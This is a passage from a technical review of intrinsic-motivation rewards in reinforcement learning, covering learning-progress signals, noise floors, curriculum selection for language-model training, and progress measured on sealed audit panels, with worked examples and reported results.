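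The critic's advantage must therefore come from the ways in which it does not track its target, most likely because it generalises. When the agent enters an unfamiliar cell in the left half, the world model's error is still high. The critic has been trained on low errors elsewhere in the same column, so it can already predict a lower one, and the difference is a rough estimate of how much is left to learn. The speed of learning fits this explanation. The world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps with the neural critic, compared with 25,300 with the table, which can't generalise between cells, and 34,400 with one-step error reduction. However, the final error with the table was almost as low as with the neural critic, so other differences, such as the delay in the table's running averages, probably matter as well.

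This grid also makes the error floor unusually easy to learn. A model that predicts 0.5 for every noisy pixel is off by 0.5 on each, whatever the pixel shows. The total error is therefore $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7.07$ on every visit, so the critic has no variation to average out.

Most noise varies more, which makes another design choice important. Bhaskara and Wang clip negative rewards to zero, reasoning that the error can't really be below its floor, but a single error can easily be below the *average* error. For the noise source with a standard deviation of 3, the average distance from the mean is 2.39 if the noise follows a bell curve. With a correct prediction of the mean and a critic that estimates this distance accurately, the rewards would average zero without clipping. With clipping, only the larger-than-average errors count, and the noise yields an average of 0.72 per visit forever.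 A learnable source whose error starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth per visit yields less than that from the fifth visit on. With hundreds of independent pixels, the fluctuations would be much smaller relative to the error, but they would not vanish.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, in which a model predicts both the next observation and the variance around it, an estimate of the noise. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of that variance. The paper tests the method in small worlds of four and six rooms, with and without a TV that the agent can trigger. Without the TV, the agent explored about as well as one rewarded for plain prediction error, but with the TV, it was the only agent that explored much of the world.

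The learned variance has the same weakness as the critic. The training loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the current average squared error, whatever the source of that error. If a model keeps predicting 0 for something that is always 1, the best-fitting variance is 1 and the reward is zero, although the error is entirely learnable. The method works when the prediction improves before the variance estimate rises to match the error.

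### Predicting the previous model's error

Hou and colleagues estimate an earlier error instead of a final one. Their agent updates its dynamics model periodically. A second network, the *error model*, learns from a short queue of recent transitions how large the error of the previous version was for a given observation and action. The reward is

$$r_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t,$$

where $g$ is the error model's prediction and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error on the new observation. The error model predicts on the same logarithmic scale.

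The agent computes this reward before its model trains on the new observation, which avoids the same-sample bias. On a source of pure noise, both versions of the model have the same average error, so the average reward is zero.

Achiam and Sastry's reward scores the old and new models on the same outcome, which cancels most of the randomness. In the reward considered here, the first term is an average and the second depends on a single outcome, so the randomness remains. For a single normally distributed number, the log of the squared error has a standard deviation of about 2.2, while halving the error on a learnable source raises the reward by only 0.69. The variation is far smaller for large images of independent random pixels.

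The other side effect is that the logarithm makes the reward measure relative improvement, so halving an error of 8 earns the same as halving an error of 0.008. If a source has no noise, the logarithm of the error has no lower limit, and an agent could in principle keep earning rewards for ever smaller refinements of a nearly perfect prediction.

Hou and colleagues prove two properties of an idealised version of the reward. It is never less than the information gain divided by a positive constant, and, under a further condition on the model, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. A small reward therefore guarantees a small information gain, but a large reward can also accompany a small gain, so the inequality is weaker than their term "monotone indicator" implies. Unlike the algorithm, the idealised reward averages the old error over all the parameters the learner considered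 possible and scores the new model on data that model has already fitted.

Another proof is meant to show that the error model is necessary because, with a single old model in its place, the reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information. This requires the old model to fit the data better than the new one. That can't happen if the new model is the best possible fit, which is the paper's recommended choice. The reward could still be zero after a gain in information if the old model happened to fit the data as well as the new one. The experiments don't settle whether the error model is necessary, because none of the rival methods is a progress reward that keeps an old copy of the model.

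The experiments show this resistance to noise. In one test, a network predicted the second of two handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by a copy of itself, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. The reward of Mavor-Parker and colleagues took about 400 steps and was higher for the random pairs until then.

Exploration tests had more mixed results. In a version of MountainCar with no reward for escaping the valley, Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. They then added an action that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

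| Reward | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Distance from earlier states in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus learned variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |

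Noise reduced exploration the least with Learning Progress Monitoring, but four of the other rewards led to wider exploration without noise. In the noisy version, Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over model disagreement is also small, given five runs and a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

In a maze with 2,176 positions, the method again outperformed all the others only in the noisy versions. The agent visited 1,434 positions when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when the idle action replaced its view with a random photograph. Without noise, it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 reached with a novelty reward. In the Atari game Space Invaders, adding the random photographs lowered the method's score by 3.9%, while the method that scored best without noise lost its entire score. These tests measure coverage or points, so they show that the agent avoided the noise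 but not that it learned a more accurate model.

In these tests the noise only obscures what the agent sees. When random events also affect what happens next, comparing predictions of later observations introduces another error. Suppose a TV picks one of eight pictures at random and shows it for two frames. Seeing the first frame reduces uncertainty about the second by 3 bits, although the agent has learned nothing new about how the TV works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that a reward based on later observations includes this kind of gain whenever the next state depends on the current one, and that the gain does not fade with experience. They also prove that no reward computed from a finite number of a sequence model's predictions along the agent's path can match the expected information gain in all such environments.

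### Leaving noise to the learner

Linke and colleagues instead keep the reward simple. They argue that if a system can detect that one of its learners is fitting noise, it can use the same information to make that learner take smaller steps. They call a learner that regulates itself this way *introspective*.

In their bandit test, an agent chooses among four sources of numbers, one constant, one drifting and two noisy. The score is the error in the agent's estimates of the four means, weighted equally no matter how often the agent sampled each source. Unlike coverage, this score measures how well the agent learned what it was supposed to learn.

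One of the rewards tested is the absolute difference between the average squared errors in two overlapping time windows, which is close to the usual meaning of learning progress. With a fixed step size, it led the agent to favour the drifting number for only one of twelve combinations of window length and overlap. It also worked best with slow learners, because they left more progress to measure. In a version of the test where the sources swapped roles partway through, a step size of 1/128 produced sensible choices but an average error of 0.650. With a step size of 1/4, the agent sampled the sources almost equally, but the average error was only 0.300.

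With Autostep, no setting of the windows worked, and the reason is the drifting number. A learner that keeps up with it has about the same error before every visit, so comparing errors over time shows no progress, even though the error would start to grow if the agent left. The distance the prediction moves in each update is a better guide here, because every visit removes the error that has built up since the last one. Using this distance as the reward gave the lowest average error, although two other rewards came within 0.002 of it.

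A harder test with eight sources showed larger differences between the rewards. Two of the sources drifted, one occasionally jumped by about 10, three were noisy and two were constant. The reward for movement again gave the lowest error, and the agent learned to divide its time among the three changing sources. An approximation of Bayesian surprise led the agent to choose the jumping source almost every time, which gave a higher overall error than uniform sampling. Linke and colleagues attribute this to the approximation's assumption that every source follows a bell curve.

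Even with the best reward, the agent in the eight-source test favoured the noisiest source for a while before leaving it, because Autostep needs many samples to detect that the errors keep changing sign.

It is also harder to make a neural network introspective. In these tests every source had its own learner with its own step size, so Autostep could slow learning on the noise without affecting the other learners. A network uses many of the same weights for noisy and learnable inputs. Linke and colleagues suggest that optimisers such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, could do the same job in larger systems. But the world model in the half-noise grid was trained with Adam, and one-step error reduction still drew the agent toward the noise. Adam takes smaller steps when gradients keep changing sign, but it doesn't shrink them to zero.

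### How much is left, and how fast it is being learned

Error above the floor measures how much is left to learn, while error reduction measures how fast the agent is learning. Bhaskara and Wang treat error reduction as a poor approximation of error above the floor, but error reduction is the better reward in some situations.

The radio from the first section shows both cases. At the start, 0.2 bits are left to learn about the jingle and 2.0 about the speech. Each visit to the jingle removes half of what is left to learn about it, and each visit to the speech removes 2%. Suppose two agents know these quantities exactly. One always picks the station with the most left to learn, and the other picks the station where the next visit will reduce that amount the most. The table gives the total left to learn on both stations afterwards.

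| Situation | Most left to learn | Largest next drop |
|---|---|---|
| Steady learning, after 20 visits | 1.54 bits | 1.44 bits |
| No progress on speech for the first 50 visits, after 100 visits | 0.93 bits | 2.00 bits |

When learning is steady, the agent that follows the largest drop does better, because it quickly learns most of the jingle before turning to the speech. The other agent would make 114 visits to the speech before trying the jingle. When the speech has a plateau, the other agent does better, because it keeps listening to the speech until it starts to make progress, while the agent that follows the largest drop never leaves the jingle.

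However, a reward for what is left to learn depends on an accurate estimate of the floor. If the agent estimates the floor for static at 7.0 bits instead of 8.0, static appears to have 1.0 bit left to learn. After 35 visits to the speech, less than 1.0 bit is left to learn there, so the agent switches to static and never leaves. A reward for the actual drop would still be zero on static.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that this mistake tends to correct itself when the critic keeps learning, because a floor that is too low brings the agent back to the noise, and each visit gives the critic more data. The opposite mistake is harder to correct. If the critic sets the floor too high on a learnable cell, the clipped reward is zero, so the agent isn't rewarded for returning. In the grid, 30% of moves were random, so the critic still got some data from such cells.

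The floor can also change from moment to moment. In Kim and colleagues' simulated room, one sphere picks its next object at random but then moves toward it predictably, so the floor is high when the sphere chooses and low while it travels. An agent that learned a single average floor for this sphere would overestimate the noise during travel and underestimate it at the moment of choice.

The hardest case is a source whose error is high and has not fallen for some time. It could be noise, or it could be speech that the model will start to understand after another twenty visits. The error history is the same in both cases, so neither a learned floor nor a measured drop can tell them apart from that history alone. The agent needs other evidence, such as its experience with similar sources. In 1991 Schmidhuber treated noise and difficulty as related problems, because to handle either, an agent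 has to learn what further learning will achieve. He wanted the agent to master the easy parts of its world first, and a reward for fast learning produces that order. But the reward gives the agent no reason to move on to the hard parts if the easy ones never run out.

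## Progress measured over regions and tasks

A single transition gives a poor estimate of progress because its error depends heavily on chance. An agent can get a better estimate by grouping similar situations and measuring how fast its average error in each group has fallen over recent visits. It then uses that rate as its reward. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presents a method of this kind for robots, called *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*.

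Oudeyer and colleagues had two objections to earlier designs. The first was that the same-sample gain works only for a slow learner, because a learner that memorises every example would count its whole error as progress, including the noise. The second was to designs that compared the robot's average error now with its average error a little earlier, whatever it had been doing. Such a robot earns a reward when it stops trying to grasp an object and looks at a blank wall, because its average error falls. They wanted the robot to compare its errors only across similar situations, and to work out for itself which situations are similar.

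### The 2007 algorithm

The robot describes each situation as a list of numbers, which are its sensor readings and the settings of its motors. At first all situations belong to one region. The robot then repeats these steps:

1. It acts and predicts what its sensors will read next. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from examples in that region.
2. It adds the squared error of the prediction to the region's list of past errors.
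3. If the region now holds more than a set number of examples, such as 250, the robot splits it in two. It looks for a cut along one sensor or motor dimension that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible, measured by their variance and weighted by the number of examples. Both halves inherit the old region's list of errors.
4. It calculates the region's recent progress from the list.
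5. It chooses the next action by comparing the progress of the regions it could enter.

For the fourth step, the robot averages the last 26 errors in the region and subtracts the result from the same average 15 visits earlier:

$$\bar e(t) = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{i=0}^{25} e(t-i), \qquad \text{progress}(t) = \bar e(t-15) - \bar e(t).$$

Here $t$ counts visits to the region, so it doesn't matter how long the robot spent elsewhere. Eleven errors appear in both averages and cancel, so the robot in effect compares its latest 15 errors with the 15 from 26 to 40 visits ago.

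To choose an action, the robot draws a sample of possible actions and finds the region each would fall into. It uses each region's latest progress as a forecast and picks the action with the highest forecast. It chooses some actions at random, typically 35%, although the account of the first experiment mentions 15%. The robot looks only one step ahead. Oudeyer and colleagues kept the selection method this simple to study the progress measure by itself.

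In the first experiment, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and learned to predict its distance from the toy. The robot controlled its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound. One range of sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Another range stopped the toy, and the distance was then harder to predict but still learnable, because it depended on how the robot drove. The remaining sounds made the toy move at random. After 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and later moved on to those that stopped the toy.

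Oudeyer and colleagues tested the robot's predictions on a fixed set of situations with the harder learnable sounds. For about 3,000 actions, it did worse than a robot acting at random because it was still exploring the easy sounds. It then overtook the random robot, and over 100 runs its error levelled off about 2.6 times sooner and at a lower level. The preference for quick gains delayed the robot but did no lasting harm, because it soon learned the easy part of this world.

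### Long windows and large regions

The window length is a compromise. Suppose the average error in a region falls by 0.01 with each visit, and individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Windows compared | Measured drop | Standard deviation of the measurement | Visits until it reads zero after learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors and the 5 before them | 0.05 | 0.19 | about 10 |
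| 15 errors and the 15 before them | 0.15 | 0.11 | about 30 |
| 26 errors and 26 errors 15 visits earlier (2007) | 0.15 | 0.06 | about 40 |
| 50 errors and the 50 before them | 0.50 | 0.06 | about 100 |

With windows of five, the noise is almost four times as large as the drop, so a robot that always follows the largest measurement would mostly choose regions by chance. With windows of fifty, the drop is obvious, but the robot keeps returning to the region up to a hundred times after it has nothing left to learn there.

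The size of the regions matters even more. Suppose a tenth of a region is learnable, the rest is noise, and the robot moves around the region at random. It practises the learnable part on one visit in ten, and that part counts for a tenth of the region's average error. The average therefore falls a hundred times more slowly than it would if the learnable part had its own region. With the 2007 windows, the measured drop is 0.0015, far below the noise of 0.06.

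Something like this happened in the toy experiment, where the first split separated out the easy sounds and left the harder learnable sounds in the same region as the random ones. The robot avoided that region, so it collected enough examples for a second split only through its random actions. The error on the harder learnable sounds then began to fall.

When regions are small, measuring progress in all of them takes many actions. Each region needs 41 visits to fill both windows, so a robot with a thousand new regions would need 41,000 actions. A new region can avoid this wait by inheriting the list of errors from the region that was split, but this can create false progress. For example, if half of a region is already familiar, with an error of 0, and the other half is noise, with an error of 2, the average before the split is 1. After the split, the familiar half adds only zeros to a list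 that averages 1, and within 15 visits it shows a drop of about 0.58, although the robot has learned nothing. In the toy experiment, the error fell sharply in the easy region right after the first split and rose in the other. The split itself probably caused some of that fall.

### From predictions to skills

The same method can track an agent's success at a task instead of its prediction error. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot that sets its own goals and practises those it is improving at fastest. It first learned to move its hand, which led it to discover a joystick. The joystick controlled a toy crane that could push a ball the robot couldn't reach. Within a few hours, the robot learned to move the ball without any special reward for doing so, despite distractor objects it could never control.

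People seem to follow their own progress too. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people chose freely among four guessing games, one of which was random. A model that combined each person's recent success rate with its recent change predicted their choices better than either measure alone. People whose choices depended mainly on progress spent less time on the random game than those guided mainly by success rate.

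### Rewarding decline as well as improvement

When an agent's success at a task falls, its progress turns negative, so it avoids the task just when it needs practice. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, therefore argue for rewarding the absolute value of the change. A rise in error can mean that the agent is forgetting or that the task has changed, and in either case the agent should return to the task. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task.

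But taking the absolute value rewards forgetting as well as learning. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 20% and then recovers to 80%, the ordinary rewards add up to zero, while the absolute rewards add up to 1.2. An agent whose skills overwrite each other, like the patterns of the two lamps earlier, would collect this reward every time it forgot and relearned a skill.

The absolute reward also rewards noise again. Errors that vary at random produce measured rises as often as drops, and these cancel in the ordinary reward but add up in the absolute one. In the example above, a source of pure noise would yield an average reward of 0.05 per measurement with the 2007 windows and 0.15 with windows of five, which is three times the real drop of 0.05 in the region where the robot is learning. Mittal and Gupta's limit on the reward from noise doesn't apply to the absolute reward, because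 it requires the agent to subtract every rise in loss.

For tasks that end in success or failure, how much chance distorts the absolute reward depends on the task. An impossible task always fails, so its success rate never changes and the reward is zero. The measured success rate varies most for a task that succeeds half the time by luck. The agent also needs to detect forgetting, but if it records its success only on the tasks it practises, it won't discover a decline on another task until it happens to return to it.

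### Learning progress over goals in language

Goals written in language are hard to group. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 248 million parameters to act in Little-Zoo, a text world where it can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. A goal consists of an instruction and the objects in the scene. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for example because there was no water for the plants. Only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest task. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, which is too few to measure a separate learning curve for each one.

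MAGELLAN instead learns to predict the agent's success from the text of the goal. The predictor is a second trained version of the language model with a small network on top, and it learns from recent attempts. The agent stores old versions of the predictor and estimates progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the current prediction and an old one. Schmidhuber's 1991 confidence network worked similarly but predicted error instead of success. Because practice on one goal also changes the predictions for similar goals, MAGELLAN needs no fixed groups. The agent chooses a share of goals at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training, and chooses the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

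Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with uniform sampling and with methods that kept success records for each goal or for hand-made groups of goals, running each method eight times. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-made groups that reached 90% success in every category. On goals the agent had never practised, its predictions were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the separate records and 0.09 for the hand-made groups. On carnivore goals, however, MAGELLAN's average error was 0.30.

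The agent with hand-made groups learned faster still, but the grouping gave it a lot of help, because one group held all the impossible goals and each of the others held only possible goals of one kind. Gaven and colleagues note that this method would fail completely if the groups mixed possible and impossible goals. The same problem arises when a tenth of a region is learnable and the rest is noise. Another method is to pause training regularly and test the agent on every goal. That reveals both forgetting and the effects of practising related goals, but it required too much computation to run. Even testing by group took 2,048 episodes per group for every 1,000 episodes of training.

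Once the agent using MAGELLAN had mastered the easier goals and was making no progress on any others, MAGELLAN's estimates could not guide its choice of goals. The agent with hand-made groups found new learnable goals sooner because, when most goals are impossible, picking a group at random is much more likely to lead to a learnable one than picking a goal at random.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) reports a similar weakness in experiments with Craftax, a survival game. The researchers wrote 256 goals and gave them as text to a reinforcement learning agent. Choosing goals by absolute progress worked better than choosing uniformly or preferring goals of intermediate difficulty when all the goals counted equally, but it often failed when only one goal counted. After 1.5 billion steps, the agent reached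 the dungeon in 2% of attempts and never collected 64 pieces of wood or placed a furnace.

The agent had made no progress on these targets, so the method had no basis for choosing among practice goals. Pappalardo and colleagues then used a language model to predict, before training, which goals would help with which others and when each would become feasible. With these predictions added, the success rate rose to 44% for the dungeon, 17% for the wood and 79% for the furnace. Training only on the target gave 0% for all three.

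### Success rate in place of progress

Developers of reasoning models often use a signal that takes less computation. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, a common training algorithm, computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the problem's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the standard deviation. The advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

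Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, treat the average size of the advantage as an estimate of how much the model is learning. A bandit algorithm chooses among categories of problems, such as levels of difficulty, and receives this average as its reward. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct answer then has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and a wrong one has $-p/\sigma$, so the average size is

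$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{\sigma} = 2\sigma.$$

This equals 1 when the success rate is 50%, 0.6 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.2 when it is 1%. The bandit therefore favors problems that the model solves about half the time, without measuring whether the model is improving on them. *DUMP* (2025) uses the same quantity and calls it "learnability".

The curriculum beat random order in 14 of 18 comparisons on puzzles and mathematics, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the gains were uneven. On the hardest level of a number puzzle, which the models had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.2% for the smaller model and fell from 56.6% to 55.5% for the larger one. The largest relative gain, 33%, was on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 7.5% to 10%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30.

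Success rate is a good substitute for progress if every task follows the same S-shaped learning curve. On a logistic curve, the standard curve of this shape, the success rate $p$ rises at a speed of $k\,p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 50%. The constant $k$ describes how quickly the learner picks up that kind of task. If $k$ is the same for all tasks, ranking them by $p(1-p)$ also ranks them by speed.

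### When the substitution fails

The clearest failure is on a task with $k = 0$. If a set of true-or-false questions has a random answer key, the model will always be right half the time, so the questions will always get the highest score, even though measured progress on them would average zero. A task with a 50% success rate can therefore be a noisy TV, although the method filters out tasks that are always too hard.

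Even when $k$ isn't zero, it can vary a lot. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. The smallest of their three models still solved 30% of these problems less than 10% of the time at the end of all three training runs, although it had found some correct answers to them during training. Putting a correct answer in every batch did not close the gap with the problems the model learned.

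In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same model and found that it did improve on the "unlearnable" problems. Its success rate on them rose by 4.2 percentage points per 100 updates, compared with 11.2 on the learnable ones. But two problems with the same low success rate can still differ almost threefold in how fast the model learns them.

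The measured success rate is also uncertain. *sGPO* (2026) removes problems that the model solves more than 75% of the time and sets aside those with no correct answer in eight attempts, apart from a small sample that it mixes into training. A problem with a true success rate of 5% has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts, so a filter like this sets aside many problems that the model can sometimes solve. Chakma and colleagues repeatedly identified the hard problems using 8 to 16 answers per problem and found that the resulting sets overlapped by only 63 to 73%. They estimate that a 90% overlap would take 242 answers per problem.

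Measuring progress directly is even harder. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from 5% to 9%, and each rate is estimated from eight answers, the estimated change has a standard error of about 13 points. This is a good reason to use success rates for single problems and measure progress only over larger groups. *Ladders of Thought* (2026), for example, groups problems by number of reasoning steps and rewards a bandit for the gain in accuracy over a baseline.

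Problems of intermediate difficulty may also be the wrong ones to practise. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that choosing problems with the most varied rewards maximises expected improvement. But it also cites an experiment by Pikus and colleagues in which the hardest problems gave much larger gains than uniform sampling. According to *CircuitLens* (2026), selecting for intermediate difficulty can do worse than random selection on the hardest problems. A model may improve fastest on medium problems and still learn little from them that it needs for harder ones.

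Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* by measuring improvement on the problems they want a student model to solve. They start from a set of hard mathematics problems that the student failed in all 128 attempts. A teacher model writes practice problems for the student, and its reward is how much the student improves on some of the hard problems after practising.

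## Progress on the agent's own data and progress on a target distribution

Fresh samples, noise floors and larger groups help an agent measure how much it has improved on the data it collects, but they don't address which data it collects. An agent could measure progress on its own training stream without error and still get no better at predicting the target distribution.

Let $L_t$ be the expected loss on the data that the agent collects at step $t$. Its reward at that step is $L_t(\theta_{t-1}) - L_t(\theta_t)$, and over $T$ steps the rewards add up to

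$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_t(\theta_{t-1}) - L_t(\theta_t)\big] = L_1(\theta_0) - L_T(\theta_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big[L_{t+1}(\theta_t) - L_t(\theta_t)\big].$$

If the agent collected the same kind of data at every step, the last sum would be zero and the total reward would equal the total fall in loss. When the data change, each term in that sum is the model's loss on the new data minus the same model's loss on the old data. The agent therefore increases its total reward whenever it switches from data it predicts well to data it predicts badly. Its designers want this if the new data matter to them. But the agent earns just as much from irrelevant data, or from data it once predicted well and has since forgotten, like the patterns of the two lamps.

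### Steady progress and a rising target loss

Mittal and Gupta construct a minimal case in which every step shows progress and the target loss never falls. The model has two parameters. The target loss depends on only one, and the loss on the training stream on only the other. In the invented version below, the target loss is $(1-a)^2$ and the stream loss is $(1-b)^2$. Each update moves $b$ halfway to 1 and pushes $a$ a tenth further from 1.

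| Update | $b$ | Stream loss | Reward | $a$ | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.000 | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.750 | −0.1 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.188 | −0.2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.016 | 0.047 | −0.3 | 1.69 |

After three updates the agent has collected a reward of 0.98, and the target loss has risen by 69%.

The proof requires only that such a sequence of parameters exists. An ordinary gradient step would not change $a$, because the stream loss does not depend on it, and the target loss would stay at 1. Training on the stream can raise the target loss only if the two losses depend on shared weights, as they do in a neural network. Shared weights can also lower the target loss, since something learned on the stream may carry over to the target, and the reward is the same in both cases.

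Because the stream in this example never changes, the reward runs out at a total of 1. It would not run out if the supply of new patterns were endless, as with the red boxes.

### Progress on a sealed test set

Mittal and Gupta's remedy is to compute the reward on a fixed distribution that the agent cannot choose, alter or train on. They call this a *sealed audit*. If the audit distribution is the target $\mu$, the reward is the prediction gain on the target from the first section, and its total is easy to work out:

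$$r_t = L_\mu(\theta_{t-1}) - L_\mu(\theta_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = L_\mu(\theta_0) - L_\mu(\theta_T).$$

The terms cancel as in the derivation of Curiosity-Critic, so the total reward depends only on the first and last models. The agent cannot collect more reward than the model's overall improvement, however it chooses its data. Mittal and Gupta call the reward "Goodhart-resistant" for this reason, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it. Their limit on how much reward an agent can get from noise follows from the same sum.

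In practice the reward comes from a *panel* of $n$ test examples. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the panel loss and the true loss for any model the agent could reach. The rewards on the panel still cancel except at the two ends, and the panel can be wrong by at most $\Delta$ at each end. The total reward is therefore at most

$$L_\mu(\theta_0) - L_\mu(\theta_T) + 2\Delta,$$

however many steps the agent takes. For $N$ possible models and a loss between 0 and $R$, a standard result gives

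$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Mittal and Gupta cap their loss at about 4.6 nats. With 512 test examples and a thousand possible models, $2\Delta$ is 0.94 nats by the formula at 95% confidence, and with a million models it is 1.20. Halving it takes four times as many examples. The whole true improvement in one of their experiments was about 0.73 nats, so a limit of this size does not rule out an agent earning that much reward without improving at all. The formula is cautious, though, and pooling the panels for all 24 kinds of puzzle in their experiments would lower the limit for a thousand models to 0.19. Neural networks are harder to handle because they can reach so many different models. If a network can memorise the panel, the inequality still holds, but $\Delta$ is too large to be useful.

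### How the guarantee fails

The cancellation requires a negative reward whenever the model gets worse. Suppose the target loss alternates between 1.0 and 0.6. If negative rewards are clipped to zero, each drop to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.4, so the agent collects a total reward of 20 over a hundred steps without any lasting improvement. When Mittal and Gupta tested clipping, the rewards added up to 1.42 nats while the true loss rose by 0.07.

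The panel also has to stay out of the training data. After a model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples, its loss on the panel fell by 2.39 nats, but its loss on fresh examples rose by 1.50 nats.

An agent can overfit a panel without seeing it. In another test, an attacker proposed changes to a model and received only the resulting scores. After 8,000 queries on a panel of 200 examples, the apparent progress exceeded the progress on fresh examples by 3.24 nats, about twice the theorem's limit of 1.64 for 8,000 models chosen in advance. That limit does not apply here, because the attacker chose each model based on earlier scores and so could have reached far more than 8,000 models. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs on panels of up to 800 examples and in none on panels of 3,200 or more.

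Releasing less information also stopped it. Rounding the scores or releasing only one score reduced the excess to zero, as did a *ladder*, which normally reports a new score only when it clearly beats the best so far. But a ladder is an awkward source of reward because it hides declines, so the agent would keep the reward for its best model even after its model got worse. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample left an excess of 1.37 nats, which is under the limit but not small.

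Scoring the training stream has the largest effect on the totals. Total progress on the stream was 29 to 30 nats, about forty times the 0.72 to 0.74 nats on the sealed panel. The ratio was about the same with no added bias in the stream as with moderate bias, so biased data cannot be the main cause. Relearning and the same-sample gain are more likely explanations, since both can add reward at every step without a lasting fall in loss. With the strongest bias, the target loss rose slightly.

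### What the audited reward achieved

Mittal and Gupta also tested whether their reward leads to good training data. Over 5,000 updates, an EXP3 bandit chose among 32 kinds of grid puzzle modelled on the ARC reasoning tests. Twenty-four had a rule the model could learn, and the other eight were noise. The methods differed only in their reward, except for uniform sampling and an "oracle" that sampled only the learnable puzzles. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

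| Method | Accuracy | Loss (nats) | Share of training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.391 | 1.728 | 0% |
| Audited progress | 0.387 | 1.748 | 21.9% |
| Uniform sampling | 0.376 | 1.773 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 1.751 | 25.1% |
| Error on features the agent can influence | 0.347 | 1.808 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 1.845 | 50.4% |

Audited progress gave the highest accuracy apart from the oracle. Its lead over uniform sampling was small but too consistent to be chance, and was about three quarters of the oracle's lead. On the loss, which is what the reward measures, its lead was a little over half of the oracle's, and random network distillation did almost as well.

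The bandit rewarded with audited progress still spent 21.9% of its training on noise, only three percentage points less than uniform sampling. Rewarding the bandit with the error on features the agent can influence led to less training on noise but also to a worse model than uniform sampling, so avoiding noise is evidently not enough. That bandit presumably spent too much time on learnable puzzles that did little to improve the model on the others. The oracle identifies which puzzles are noise but not the best order for training on the rest, so it is not an upper limit.

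The table omits the comparison that matters most here, a bandit rewarded with progress on its own training stream. The two totals differ by a factor of forty, but this does not mean that the bandit would have picked worse data. A bandit chooses between sources based on differences in their rewards, and those differences could be similar under both rewards.

The theorem limits how much reward an agent can earn without improving, but it does not guarantee improvement. An agent that never updates its model earns nothing and still satisfies the theorem. A policy that earned the largest possible undiscounted total would end with the best model any policy could produce for the target, but finding such a policy is a separate problem. EXP3 is designed to do nearly as well as the best single source, whereas good training may need several sources in the right order. The gain on a target after one update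 can't reliably reveal that order, because it is noisy and misses later effects. Mittal and Gupta also warn that a sound audit is no evidence that the audit distribution covers everything its users care about.

### Reducible holdout loss

Measuring the target gain of every candidate example would mean training on each one and then scoring the model on the panel. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, found a way to estimate it from the loss on the candidate itself. Let $D$ be the data the model has trained on and $H$ a holdout set from the target. For an ideal Bayesian learner, Bayes' rule gives

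$$L(H; D) - L(H; D \cup (x,y)) = L(y|x; D) - L(y|x; D \cup H),$$

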